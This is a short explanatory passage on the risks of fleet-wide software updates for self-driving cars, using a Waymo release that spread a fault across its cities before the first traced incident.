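Fleet-wide updates are an advantage only if the company finds faults quickly and its repairs work, since an update can also spread a new fault. Companies can limit the damage by trying each release on a few cars first, but those cars may never encounter the situation that triggers the fault. The August release reached most of Waymo's cars only in mid-September, and the first incident that Waymo traced to it happened on September 22. By then, cars with the fault were driving in every city the company served.
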